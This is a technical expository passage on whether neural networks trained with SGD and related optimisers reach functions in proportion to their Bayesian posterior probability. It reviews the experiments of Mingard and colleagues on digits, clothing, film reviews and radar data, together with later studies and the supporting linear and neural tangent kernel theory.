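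Rescaling can also hide a difference between training and the posterior. Suppose the posterior gave 99% of its probability to functions the optimiser never found and divided the other 1% among the functions it did find, in the same proportions as training did. With CE loss, the researchers calculate posterior probabilities only for functions that the optimiser found. Their raw total would be 0.01, so rescaling would multiply each by 100, and the graph would show excellent agreement. Mingard and colleagues reply that a significant number of other high-probability functions would show up as a lack of correlation, but in this example the correlation is perfect.

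The MSE experiments guard against this because the researchers sample the posterior independently of training. They intended rescaling for systems where the MSE samples showed that the optimiser finds functions holding almost all the posterior probability. The digits meet that condition, but the other two systems don't clearly meet it, since the functions found by both methods held 43% of the sampled posterior probability on the radar data and 54% on the film reviews. Some of the shortfall on the film reviews must come from the small sample of 2,200 trained networks. Correcting the target from 1 to about one half would change the factors by only about two, which is minor beside 115,000.

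For the LSTM, the researchers also compared the frequencies from CE training with 10,000 samples from the MSE posterior, which involves no EP or rescaling. The probabilities were of the same order of magnitude. This suggests that most of the missing factor of 115,000 was an error in EP, although the comparison mixes two different losses and the samples were small.

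## How closely did the two distributions agree, and on which networks and data?

Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with the posterior on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar signals. They report a correlation on all four, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. For the digits, they had a million trained networks and a million posterior samples, but they had only 2,200 networks trained on the film reviews with MSE. In one of the clothing experiments, nearly every network ended at the same function, which left almost no other functions to compare.

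### The main experiment on digits

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. The researchers labelled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, and used 10,000 images for S and 100 for E. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and a single output. They trained it with plain SGD on the MSE loss, using a batch size of 32 and a learning rate (which scales each step) of 0.01, the defaults in the Keras software library.

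They trained a million such networks and drew a million samples from the exact MSE posterior of the matching Gaussian process (GP). The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of E on average, and the GP samples 1.61%. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the GP samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both sets.

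The researchers plotted P_SGD against P_B for each function on logarithmic axes, so perfect agreement would put every point on the diagonal. The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Since the average function has a probability of only about 10^−30, two methods that both give a function a probability near 10^−3 have singled out the same function from a very large number, even if one probability is three times the other.

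The two distributions are still not identical. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. With a million samples, chance would move each average by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so the gap is real. It matters little for explaining why the network generalises at all, because guessing would give an error of 50% and both methods remove about 48 points of that. The 0.27-point difference between them is a little over half a percent of that reduction. The gap matters more to someone trying to get the best accuracy out of this network, since SGD made about a sixth more mistakes than the posterior. In this experiment, whatever SGD added to the bias of the untrained network made its accuracy worse.

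About 23,000 SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the GP sample, but only about 400 GP samples landed on functions that SGD never reached. These numbers would have been roughly equal if both samples had come from the same distribution, because the samples were the same size. Some SGD runs therefore end at functions that are very rare under the posterior. Those runs could explain the whole difference in average error only if their functions made about 13 mistakes each, so SGD probably also shifts some probability towards higher-error functions among the 913 shared ones.

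### Why so few functions dominate

An average error near 2% doesn't necessarily concentrate 90% of the probability on a few tens of functions. If SGD mislabelled all 100 images equally often, it would take more than a million functions to make up 90% of it.

The real number is so much smaller because a few difficult images account for most of the mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of mislabelling an image varied by many orders of magnitude across E. If five images are each mislabelled in a substantial share of runs, they are enough to produce 2^5 = 32 common functions, one for each combination of right and wrong answers.

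The most probable function in the main experiment made one error rather than none, which supports this. If mistakes on different images are independent, a function that gets only image i wrong is more probable than the perfect labelling exactly when the chance of getting image i wrong is above one half. So there is apparently one digit in E that these networks usually mislabel, and it alone contributes at least 0.5 of the 1.61 errors that GP samples make on average.

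The researchers estimated each image's error rate under SGD and under the GP, and the two rates agreed fairly closely for the images misclassified most often. They say this helps to explain why the function probabilities agree. If the rates agree and mistakes are nearly independent, multiplying the rates together will give similar probabilities for hundreds of functions. The 913 points are therefore not 913 separate confirmations, because much of the agreement comes from SGD and the GP misclassifying the same images at about the same rates.

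The researchers also checked that the result did not depend on one choice of E. With a different set of 100 digits, Adam and the CE loss, the graph looked much the same, although the average error fell from 2.20% to 1.62% and the slope changed slightly. They then repeated the MSE comparison with 50 digits and a million SGD runs, using a batch size of 128. The GP's average error was 3.22%, against 2.64% for SGD, and SGD found practically every function in the GP sample. The two distributions still broadly matched, but which method generalised slightly better depended on the set-up.

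### Functions with many errors

Sampling can only find functions with a probability of roughly one in a million or more. For less likely functions, Mingard and colleagues used expectation propagation (EP) to estimate the probabilities of 20 randomly flipped labellings at each level of error from 0% to 100%.

The average log-probability fell almost in a straight line as the error rose, so each additional error divided the typical probability by roughly the same factor. This factor has to be large for the posterior to favour functions with few errors, because the number of functions grows very quickly with the number of errors. If all images were equally difficult and the average error were the GP's 1.61%, the factor would be about 61.

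| Errors on E | Number of such functions | Probability of each, relative to the perfect labelling | Total share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.016 | 32% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.00027 | 26% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0000044 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10^−18 | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 10^−89 | 10^−61 |

Each error divides a function's probability by 61, which outweighs the growth in the number of functions after the first error. From no errors to one, the number of functions rises 100-fold, so their total probability rises even though each function is less probable. The number then rises by factors of 49.5 and 32.7 for the second and third errors, so the total probability falls by a larger factor each time. The network needs a strong bias towards low-error functions to generalise. If each error divided the probability by only 2, functions with about 33 errors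 would dominate, and the network would be nearly useless.

The table is a simplification. Real images differ in difficulty, and a random flip usually affects an image that the networks almost never get wrong, so the probability of a randomly chosen function should fall more steeply than the table shows. The researchers describe the posterior probabilities as varying over hundreds of orders of magnitude.

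The same unevenness helps to explain why EP's estimates for the digits add up to about 0.1 instead of 1. Twenty random picks from the 100 functions with one error have about an 80% chance of missing the one that was most probable in the main experiment, and 20 picks from the 4,950 functions with two errors cover 0.4% of them. Using the 0–1 likelihood here instead of the main experiment's MSE likelihood should not change the trend much, since the researchers estimate that the two give probabilities that differ by less than a few orders of magnitude.

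This curve describes only the posterior. Nobody measured P_SGD for functions with many errors, because no feasible number of training runs would find any particular one. Mingard and colleagues argue that the agreement among the common functions implies that SGD must also give high-error functions far lower probabilities on average. That holds for any optimiser, whether or not it agrees with the posterior. There are about 10^29 functions with 50 errors, so their average probability cannot exceed 10^−29, whereas the common functions have measured probabilities above 10^−5. The researchers say they can only conjecture the more interesting possibility, that P_SGD falls exponentially with error as P_B does.

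### Error and complexity

The researchers also examined whether the functions with high posterior probability were simple. They used the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs in E for which the network gives a different label to some other input in a small box around them. A high ratio means that many inputs lie near the boundary between the two classes, which suggests a complicated function.

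Across 500 labellings of E with different numbers of errors, the ratio rose with error and fell as the posterior probability rose. Simple functions therefore tended to be both more probable and more accurate. A similar pattern held for the prior across 100 generated labellings of S with between 0 and 10,000 errors.

One reason for caution about this result is that, to measure the ratio for a given labelling, the researchers had to train a network to reproduce it, so the measurement includes any effect of training. They think this effect is small, partly because Valle Pérez and colleagues had found very similar results on CIFAR-10 without training the network. A bigger problem is that the researchers made the high-error functions by flipping labels at random. This creates isolated exceptions, such as a 4 labelled odd among many 4s labelled even, and a function with many isolated exceptions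 will nearly always be complicated. The method would hardly ever produce a simple function that makes many mistakes, such as one that calls every 4 odd. The experiment therefore shows that random errors make a function complex and improbable, but it provides little evidence about simple functions that are systematically wrong.

### The other networks and datasets

The table below lists the main comparisons on all four datasets. Shared mass is the fraction of each method's total probability that falls on functions both methods found. It is missing for the CE experiments because they had no independent GP sample.

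| Network | Data | Size of S / E | Optimiser and loss | Samples, trained / GP | Mean error, trained / GP | Shared mass, trained / GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 1,024 | Digits | 10,000 / 100 | SGD, MSE | 10^6 / 10^6 | 1.88% / 1.61% | 97.70% / 99.96% |
| Convolutional, with max-pooling | Clothing | 10,000 / 100 | SGD, MSE | 2,000 / 10^5 | 2.01% / 2.00% | over 99% / over 99% |
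| LSTM | Film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | Adadelta, MSE | 2,200 / 26,000 | 5.22% / 5.04% | 77.0% / 54.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 256 | Radar | 301 / 50 | Adam, MSE | not given | 4.59% / 5.41% | 99.8% / 43.1% |
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 1,024 | Digits | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, CE | 10^6 / none | 2.20% / none | none |
| Fully connected, 2 layers of 1,024 | Clothing | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, CE | not given / none | 2.11% / none | none |
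| Convolutional | Clothing | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, CE | not given / none | 2.25% / none | none |
| Convolutional, with max-pooling | Clothing | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, CE | not given / none | 1.96% / none | none |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | Adam, CE | 10^4 / none | 4.28% / none | none |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 256 | Radar | 301 / 50 | Adam, CE | not given / none | 5.88% / none | none |

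Adadelta, like Adam, is a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. The choice of optimiser and the size of S both change the frequencies somewhat.

### Clothing and the effect of max-pooling

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains pictures of clothing in ten classes. Mingard and colleagues merged these into two classes, with T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and bags in one, and trousers, dresses, sandals, trainers and ankle boots in the other. They consider Fashion-MNIST harder than MNIST.

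They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on it as well as the fully connected network. A CNN slides small filters across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Theirs had 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and one output. Some versions added max-pooling, which divides each filter's output into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so a small shift in an object's position makes less difference.

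With Adam and the CE loss, P_Adam and P_B were strongly correlated for all three networks. The points lay further from the line of equality than in the MSE experiments, and the researchers think EP may be the cause. The plain CNN had a slightly higher error than the fully connected network (2.25% against 2.11%), but with max-pooling the CNN's error fell to 1.96%.

Much of that improvement came from one function, the most probable of those that mislabel only one of the 100 images. When the researchers added max-pooling, the trained networks produced this function noticeably more often, and its posterior probability also rose. The posterior is calculated without any training, and it changed because max-pooling changes the kernel of the Gaussian process. This is better evidence for the volume account than another correlation on a single network would be, because it shows that a change in architecture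 can improve the trained network by changing the prior. However, the evidence covers only one change of architecture, one dataset and mainly one function. The size of the change is also hard to compare, because EP's errors might differ between the two kernels.

The researchers also tried batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. The CNN with both max-pooling and batch normalisation had an error of 2.11%, and they describe the effect as relatively small. This experiment did not test whether the posterior predicts the effect of batch normalisation, because they used the same kernel as before, which did not include it.

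For the CNN with max-pooling, they also ran an MSE comparison, which avoids EP. They trained 2,000 networks with SGD and drew 100,000 samples from the GP, and the average errors were 2.01% for SGD and 2.00% for the GP. The same function accounted for more than 99% of the results from each method. Because the average errors are so close to 2%, that function must mislabel exactly two of the 100 images.

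The match is close, but the test is limited. Fewer than 20 of the 2,000 trained networks learned a different function, so at most one other function could have appeared ten times, the minimum the researchers normally require before plotting a measured frequency. The experiment shows that training and the posterior concentrate on the same two mistakes out of 4,950 possible pairs, but unlike the digit experiment, it cannot show whether they agree on the relative frequencies of less common functions.

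### Film reviews and radar

The text task was to classify about 50,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The network had a layer that turned words into lists of numbers, an LSTM layer with 256 outputs, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a single output.

They trained 10,000 of these networks with Adam and the CE loss and reported a "reasonable correlation" with the posterior. Because of the very large rescaling, this graph can show only that the two methods rank the functions similarly. In the EP estimates, the posterior also strongly favoured functions with few errors, and the functions Adam found were among the small fraction with high probability and low error.

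The MSE comparison used 2,200 networks trained with Adadelta and 26,000 GP samples, and did not require expectation propagation (EP). The average errors were close, at 5.22% for the networks and 5.04% for the GP samples, or about 2.6 and 2.5 reviews out of 50. Both methods found the functions expressed by 77.0% of the trained networks and 54.1% of the GP samples.

These shares look worse than those for the digits, but two samples this small and unequal in size could give this pattern whether their distributions are the same or moderately different. The 2,200 runs are too few to tell which is the case.

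The radar data come from the small ionosphere dataset, in which each example has 34 measurements of a signal returned from the upper atmosphere. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 256 units on 301 examples and tested them on 50. With Adam and the MSE loss, they found a "fairly good correlation".

Here the GP sample included 99.8% of what training found, but the trained networks found functions that held only 43.1% of the GP's probability. The researchers attribute the functions that training missed to the level of sampling, but they do not give the number of samples for this experiment. The average errors, 4.59% for Adam and 5.41% for the GP, suggest that undersampling is not the whole explanation, because a small sample makes an average noisier but not systematically lower. If there were at least a few thousand runs, a gap of 0.82 points would be far too large for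 chance, so Adam must have favoured functions with fewer errors than the posterior does.

The posterior's bias was also weaker on the radar data than on the digits or clothing, meaning its probabilities fell less steeply as errors increased. This may be why the optimiser had more influence. The researchers expect SGD to follow the posterior when some functions are vastly more probable than others. Corrupting the training labels on the digits weakens both the bias and the agreement.

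The evidence for close agreement in individual probabilities comes mainly from one architecture, the fully connected network on digits, where the researchers could sample both distributions heavily and avoid EP. The clothing experiments extend the agreement in how functions are ranked to CNNs. The film reviews give some support for rough agreement for the LSTM. On the radar data, the optimiser appears to have departed from the posterior in a way that improved accuracy.

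### Comparisons since 2021

No published study seems to have repeated this comparison, function by function, on a transformer (the architecture of current language models) or on any task much larger than these. The closest follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), trained small fully connected networks to learn functions of a few binary inputs. One experiment used the MSE loss and three target functions of increasing complexity. For each target, the paper compared the GP posterior with the results of training a network of ten 64-unit layers with Adam. It grouped the functions by complexity and reported that the two distributions were approximately equal.

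Grouping by complexity makes this a coarser test than the one on digits. If training and the posterior both put 30% of their probability on functions of one complexity, they could still favour different functions within that group. But the experiment deliberately varies the complexity of the target, which the image and text experiments could not do.

On larger tasks, existing comparisons mostly measure average accuracy. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes the accuracy of infinite-width Gaussian processes and SGD-trained networks as generally in "remarkably close agreement". This is evidence that a network's prior before training can account for most of its generalisation. But two classifiers that each misclassify 30% of images may misclassify different ones, which average accuracy would not reveal.

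*Neural Redshift* (2024), a study of networks with random weights, calls the function-level evidence that SGD approximates Bayesian inference "preliminary". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges the strong claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". That judgement concerns the probability of ending at particular weights, and it rests partly on a toy model in which SGD departs from the posterior on small scales. It does not directly contradict the digit experiment, because many settings of the weights give the same function. SGD could reach those settings in the wrong proportions and still reach each function about as often as the posterior predicts.

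Repeating the digit experiment on a language model would require changes to the method as well as more computing time. The method counts only networks that make no mistakes on S, but developers don't normally train large language models to predict every word of their training text correctly. Because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, separate training runs would also rarely produce the same string of answers, so researchers would first have to choose a coarser description of its behaviour to count.

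## When do the two distributions come apart?

Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the "first order" determinant of where training ends, and the remaining differences as "second order". In a mathematical approximation, the first-order term gives most of a quantity and second-order terms make smaller corrections. Here, "first order" means that P_OPT and P_B roughly agree on a logarithmic scale, and "second order" refers to the differences that change when researchers adjust the optimiser or its settings.

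Second-order differences can still affect accuracy a good deal. On the seven-input network, training with the CE loss made the most likely functions about twice as probable as under the posterior. If the correct function has a probability of 30% under the posterior and 60% after training, its point on a logarithmic graph moves by less than a third of an order of magnitude, but the share of networks that make any mistake falls from 70% to 40%.

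Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, summarises the usual departure with an approximate formula:

P_OPT(f|S) ∝ P_B(f|S)^a

If a is 1, training reproduces the posterior. Mingard reports that a is typically 1 or a little more, so training tends to make functions that are likely under the posterior more likely and unlikely ones less likely. In the earlier example with functions A to D, a value of 1.2 would raise the probability of A from 80% to 85% and lower that of D from 0.2% to 0.06%. The graphs for the CE loss probably exaggerate this effect, because expectation propagation (EP) makes the posterior look flatter than it is.

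### Corrupted labels

The largest mismatch in the 2020 study appeared when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. They used the fully connected network with the MSE loss, 10,000 training digits and a test set of 50. If they drew each new label at random from the two classes, about half of the 2,000 randomised labels would have been wrong. They still counted a run only if the network fitted every label in S, including the wrong ones.

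| | Clean labels | 20% randomised |
|---|---|---|
| SGD runs | 10^6 | 10^5 |
| Mean error, SGD | 2.64% | 13.4% |
| Mean error, GP samples | 3.22% | 5.80% |

With corrupted labels, the functions found by both methods held 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD therefore found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the GP sample. The posterior was still quite concentrated. About 24,300 SGD runs ended at shared functions, so 99.3% of the posterior's probability was on at most about 24,300 of the roughly 10^15 ways to label 50 images.

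A small GP sample could make the overlap look worse than it is, but it could not explain why SGD made more than twice as many mistakes. The mismatch also runs against the idea that SGD is what makes networks generalise, since a random sample from the posterior would have been the better classifier here. (The caption to this graph names SGD as the optimiser and then, in its last lines, Adam. The appendix repeats the graph and mentions only SGD, so Adam is probably a slip.)

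The researchers attribute the mismatch to a weaker bias toward low-error functions in the posterior. They used EP to estimate how a function's posterior probability changes with its error when 0%, 20% or 50% of the labels are corrupt. The probability fell less steeply with error as corruption increased. With corrupt labels, it fell too slowly to offset the growing number of functions at higher errors.

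Under the earlier simplifying assumption that every image is equally difficult, each extra error made a function about 30 times less probable among the GP samples with clean labels and about 16 times less probable with corrupted ones. For SGD, the factor fell from about 37 to about 6.

The optimiser's own bias matters more when the posterior only weakly favours some functions over others. Suppose training makes one function ten times as likely as its posterior probability implies. A function that is a thousand times more probable under the posterior would still come up far more often, but a function that is only three times more probable would come up less often.

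This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Corrupted labels also take longer to fit, as Zhang and colleagues found with random labels, so the final weights may be further from their random starting values. A cleaner test would weaken the posterior's bias without making S harder to fit.

### Fewer training examples

Shrinking the training set is close to such a test. With 1,000 correctly labelled digits, the posterior is conditioned on less information about the task, but there are no wrong labels for the network to memorise. Mingard and colleagues trained the fully connected network on training sets S of several sizes, once with Adam and the CE loss and once with Adagrad (another variant of SGD) and the MSE loss. For the MSE loss, they also sampled the exact posterior.

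| Size of S | Adam, CE | Adagrad, MSE | GP samples, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.65% | 2.68% | 5.29% |
| 5,000 | 3.33% | 1.24% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 2.20% | 1.14% | 1.61% |
| 20,000 | 0.89% | not given | not given |

As the training set S grew from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, the most common functions became several orders of magnitude more probable under both SGD training and the posterior, and the correlation between the two distributions became much tighter. Some of that tightening must come from estimating probabilities by counting, because the measured frequencies are noisier when the error is high.

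The average errors do not have this problem, and they show the same trend. With 1,000 examples, posterior samples made about twice as many mistakes as networks trained with Adagrad, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, they made about 1.4 times as many, a gap of 0.5 points. The gap between the two ways of training also narrowed, from 4.0 points to 1.1, although they differ in both optimiser and loss.

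So the optimiser had more influence when the posterior's bias was weaker, as the researchers' explanation predicts. But Adagrad was more accurate than the posterior with few examples, whereas SGD was much less accurate than the posterior with corrupted labels. A weak bias may be a reason to expect a departure from the posterior, but it is not enough to predict whether the departure will improve accuracy.

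The overlap at 1,000 examples was also poor, though the paper's description is confusing. According to the caption, the functions found by GP sampling held only about 40% of the total probability of Adagrad's functions. But the same sentence contrasts this with larger training sets, where the shared functions held nearly all of the *posterior's* probability. The 40% may instead be a share of the posterior. That would fit the errors better, because Adagrad's functions had few errors and should mostly have appeared in the GP sample, while the GP's more scattered functions could easily be missing from Adagrad's.

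### One posterior, four optimisers

The posterior depends on the architecture, the distribution of random weights, the loss, S and E, but not on the optimiser. If training sampled from the posterior, every optimiser would produce the same distribution of functions. Mingard and colleagues tested this on the digits with the CE loss, 10,000 training images and a batch size of 128, using four variants of SGD. All four adjust each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients, but they average those gradients differently.

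| Optimiser | Mean error, stopping at zero training error | Mean error with overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

P_OPT correlated well with the posterior for all four optimisers, but their average errors differ by up to 1.6 points. Where the paper gives the number of runs, it is at least 100,000, so chance would shift an average by only about 0.005 points. At most one of the optimisers can therefore be reproducing the posterior exactly.

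The researchers also plotted the optimisers' function probabilities directly against one another. These graphs are stronger evidence of an optimiser effect than the comparisons with the posterior, because they use neither the Gaussian process nor EP, so errors in those could not have produced the differences between optimisers. Adam and Adagrad gave the same functions very similar probabilities, as did Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adadelta and RMSprop had lower errors because they reached the functions with the fewest mistakes more often.

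These differences are small beside the 50% error of guessing, but Adagrad still made about 2.6 times as many mistakes as RMSprop.

The researchers caution that the result does not make RMSprop a better optimiser in general. They used one training set and one test set, and they did not tune each optimiser's settings. The best and worst results on the test set differed by fewer than two digits out of 100.

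The paper's caption to an early graph of Adagrad, overtrained for 64 epochs with the CE loss, wrongly gives the error as 2.63%. The later comparison of optimisers gives 2.63% for Adagrad without overtraining and 2.19% with it, and the text agrees with the later figures. The published journal version has the same mistake.

### Batch size and learning rate

An optimiser's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. The researchers used Adam with the cross-entropy loss and varied the batch size on the same 10,000 digits. A batch size of 32 gives 313 updates per epoch, 128 gives 79, and 512 gives 20.

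| Batch size | Learning rate | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | default | 1.13% |
| 128 | default | 2.20% |
| 512 | default | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times the default | 2.14% |

Adam's error ranged from 1.13% to 2.67%, almost the whole range covered by the four optimisers at a single batch size. Adam with a batch size of 32 also gave function probabilities very similar to those of RMSprop with a batch size of 128. The differences in the previous table may therefore reflect the optimisers' settings as much as their rules for updating the weights.

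Earlier studies found that raising the learning rate can make up for a larger batch. One suggested reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and larger steps compensate. The error for a batch size of 512 fits that pattern. With a learning rate four times as high, it was 2.14%, close to the 2.20% for a batch size of 128.

Two distributions with similar average errors could still differ. At the default learning rate, batch sizes of 128 and 512 had different average errors. Raising the learning rate for the larger batch made the errors nearly equal, because they depend mostly on the most common functions, whose probabilities moved closer together. But the probabilities of rare functions matched less well, and the correlation over the whole range was weaker than at the default learning rate.

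With the MSE loss, the effect of batch size was reversed. Adam's error was lower with a batch size of 128 than with 32, because training with the larger batch more often reached a few functions with high posterior probability and low error. The researchers conclude that the form of the loss and the amount of training noise both influence the optimiser, and that correlations in the noise may too. The reversal is evidence against any simple claim that small-batch noise improves generalisation, although it comes from one network on one dataset.

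The two distributions still broadly matched on the digits in all of these settings. The journal version adds experiments with learning rates from 0.01 to 8 times the default and batch sizes from 32 to 512, and P_OPT remained strongly correlated with the posterior in all of them.

### Training past zero error

Stopping at the first epoch without training errors might cause some of the scatter between P_OPT and P_B. When Mingard and colleagues overtrained networks with the CE loss, the points lay closer to a single trend over the whole range of probabilities, which suggests that overtraining brings the optimiser's distribution closer to the posterior. The function with the fewest errors also became slightly more common. The researchers tentatively suggest that extra training may give the optimiser time to move among the solutions, so that where it ends depends less on which one it reached first.

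Overtraining had a smaller effect than changing the optimiser. It cut Adam's error by about half a point and Adagrad's by 0.44, but left RMSprop's almost unchanged. The gap between the best and worst optimisers narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.2. It would have disappeared if longer training had brought every optimiser to the same posterior.

With the MSE loss, overtrained Adagrad had an error of 1.53%, close to the posterior's 1.61%. Agreement was very similar without overtraining, so the extra epochs do not seem to have been necessary in that case.

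### Harder images and larger initial weights

According to the 2020 paper, the optimiser might have more influence on tasks with higher error. Mingard later tested such a task by training a small convolutional network with pooling on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and comparing it with the matching Gaussian process. The correlation between the function probabilities was weaker than on the digit or clothing datasets.

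Overall accuracy gave little sign of this, differing by only 1.4 points. The thesis reports 83.9% for the Gaussian process and 85.3% for the trained network. It labels these figures as errors, but they are presumably accuracies, because an 84% error on a two-class task would be far worse than guessing.

Comparing the two image by image was much more informative. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, and the trained network about 5% of the time. Identical distributions over functions would have the same chance of misclassifying any given image, so these two images are enough to show that the distributions differ. Mingard concludes that the network learned features of the images during training that the untrained network's prior does not capture.

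The other experiment in the thesis varied the size of the random initial weights. The 2020 paper noted that large initial weights make the prior of some networks lose its preference for simple functions, and that training might then no longer match the posterior. Mingard tested this on digits, using five-layer networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. When the standard deviation parameter σ_w of the initial weights was 1, the error was 0.29% for networks trained with Adam and 0.23% for samples from the Gaussian process. When σ_w was 5, the error was 9.81% for the trained networks and 41.0% for the samples.

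No function appeared more than once in 100,000 samples at the larger setting, so Mingard could not compare function probabilities and instead compared error rates on individual images. The trained networks behaved like the posterior average, not like single samples from the posterior. If the Gaussian process's output for an image follows a bell curve with its mean 0.23 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, a single sample will be wrong 41% of the time, but the average of many samples will nearly always be right. Mingard calculates that classifying each image by the posterior mean would give about 10% error, close to what Adam achieved.

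The difference between training and posterior sampling is no longer small here. Guessing would give 50% error, which posterior sampling reduces by only 9 points and training by about 40. The information still comes from the prior, since the posterior mean and the samples use the same kernel, but training uses far more of it than a random draw does. According to the 2020 paper, weights this large are not typical of practical networks, so this mismatch is weak evidence about networks with ordinary settings.

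## Why would training find the functions that random sampling finds?

There is no general reason why training and random sampling should produce the same functions equally often, and Mingard and colleagues would not expect it of an arbitrary learner. For linear models, however, there is a proof that the two methods do. The proof extends to very wide networks in which only the last layer learns, but it holds only approximately when every layer learns. The networks in the experiments have layers of finite width and mostly stop training as soon as they fit S, and for these the explanations are informal.

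### Sample, then optimise

A linear model computes a weighted sum of features, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …, where the features can be any functions of the input but stay fixed during training. Suppose the model has more weights than training examples, the labels contain no noise, and the starting weights are drawn from the Gaussian prior. If gradient descent on the squared error then runs until it converges, the final weights are a random draw from the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) attributes this result to a 2017 workshop paper by Matthews and colleagues. The method is called sample-then-optimise, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces it to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010.

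A model with two weights shows why it works. The training input has features (1, 0) and target 1, and the test input has features (0.6, 0.8). The model outputs w₁ on the training input and 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ on the test input. If both weights have variance 1, the kernel is 1 for each input with itself and 0.6 between the two, as in the earlier example with one training point.

Gradient descent moves w₁ to 1. It leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ has no effect on the training output. Bayes' rule gives the same distribution, because the training example determines w₁ but provides no information about w₂, so w₂ keeps its prior distribution. Either way, the test output is 0.6 + 0.8w₂, which has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8 and is positive with probability 0.773.

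The same reasoning applies to any number of weights. Each gradient step is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights move only in directions that affect the training outputs. The labels determine the final weights in those directions, and the weights keep their random starting values in all others. Steps on small batches are also weighted sums of feature vectors, so the random batches of SGD don't change the result.

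Several features of the experiments fall outside the theorem. Adam and its relatives scale each weight's step separately, which can move the weights in directions the training examples don't constrain. The Gaussian process in the MSE experiments also allows for label noise with a variance of 0.002. Sampling from a posterior with noise requires adding random noise to the training targets and penalising the weights for moving away from their starting values. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks without either. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the sample is exact only in an idealised case where the steps shrink over time, and a fixed step size makes it approximate.

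Early stopping can make a larger difference. Suppose training of the two-weight model stops as soon as the training output is positive. Half of the runs start with w₁ above 0 and stop immediately, and the test output is positive in 70.5% of these. The other runs stop just after w₁ passes 0, where the test output is positive half the time. Overall, the test output is positive in 60.2% of runs, compared with 77.3% for training to convergence and 70.5% for the posterior with the 0–1 likelihood. Real runs continue somewhat past this point, because the researchers check for errors only at the end of an epoch. Overtraining Adagrad on the MSE loss also made little difference to the agreement on digits, so early stopping probably has a much smaller effect on digits than in this example.

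The theorem doesn't apply to cross-entropy (CE). The CE loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never settle. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that a linear classifier trained with this loss, without a penalty on large weights, approaches the max-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. With enough training, a linear model would therefore end at the same function wherever it started, while the posterior spreads its probability over many functions. The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with CE must depend on stopping long before that, or on something that the linear theory leaves out.

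### Training only the last layer

A neural network's output is a weighted sum of the signals from its last hidden layer. If training changes only the last layer and leaves the earlier layers at their random starting weights, the network is a linear model whose features are those signals, so the theorem applies.

Every run has different random features, and so a different kernel. A full Bayesian calculation would also favour the hidden weights that make the training labels more likely, which is impossible when those layers are frozen. Both problems disappear at infinite width, because the kernel is then an average over infinitely many hidden units. It is therefore the same for every draw of the hidden weights, and it equals the NNGP kernel K.

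Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), most of whom had also worked on the paper that named the NNGP, give the full time course in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. After training for time t with learning rate η, the outputs on E are Gaussian with mean and covariance

μ_t = K_ES K_SS⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK_SS t)) y

Σ_t = K_EE − K_ES K_SS⁻¹ (I − e^(−2ηK_SS t)) K_SE

At t = 0 the brackets are zero, which leaves the prior. As t grows, the exponentials vanish and the formulas become the exact NNGP posterior without label noise. Training only the last layer of a very wide network on the MSE loss therefore samples from the posterior, but Mingard and colleagues trained every layer.

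### Training every layer

When every layer learns, a second kernel comes in. Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. It is a sum over all the weights in the network:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

Each derivative measures how sensitive an output is to one weight, so Θ(x, x′) measures how much the output at x changes when a gradient step corrects the output at x′.

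In a small network Θ changes as the weights change, which makes training hard to analyse. Lee and colleagues prove that the change disappears as the hidden layers widen, provided that the learning rate is below a certain threshold and the loss is MSE. Each weight moves by a vanishing amount, although together the weights still move the output by as much as the labels require. The network then behaves like a linear approximation to itself around its starting weights. At the end of training its outputs on E are

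f_end(E) = f_0(E) + Θ_ES Θ_SS⁻¹ (y − f_0(S))

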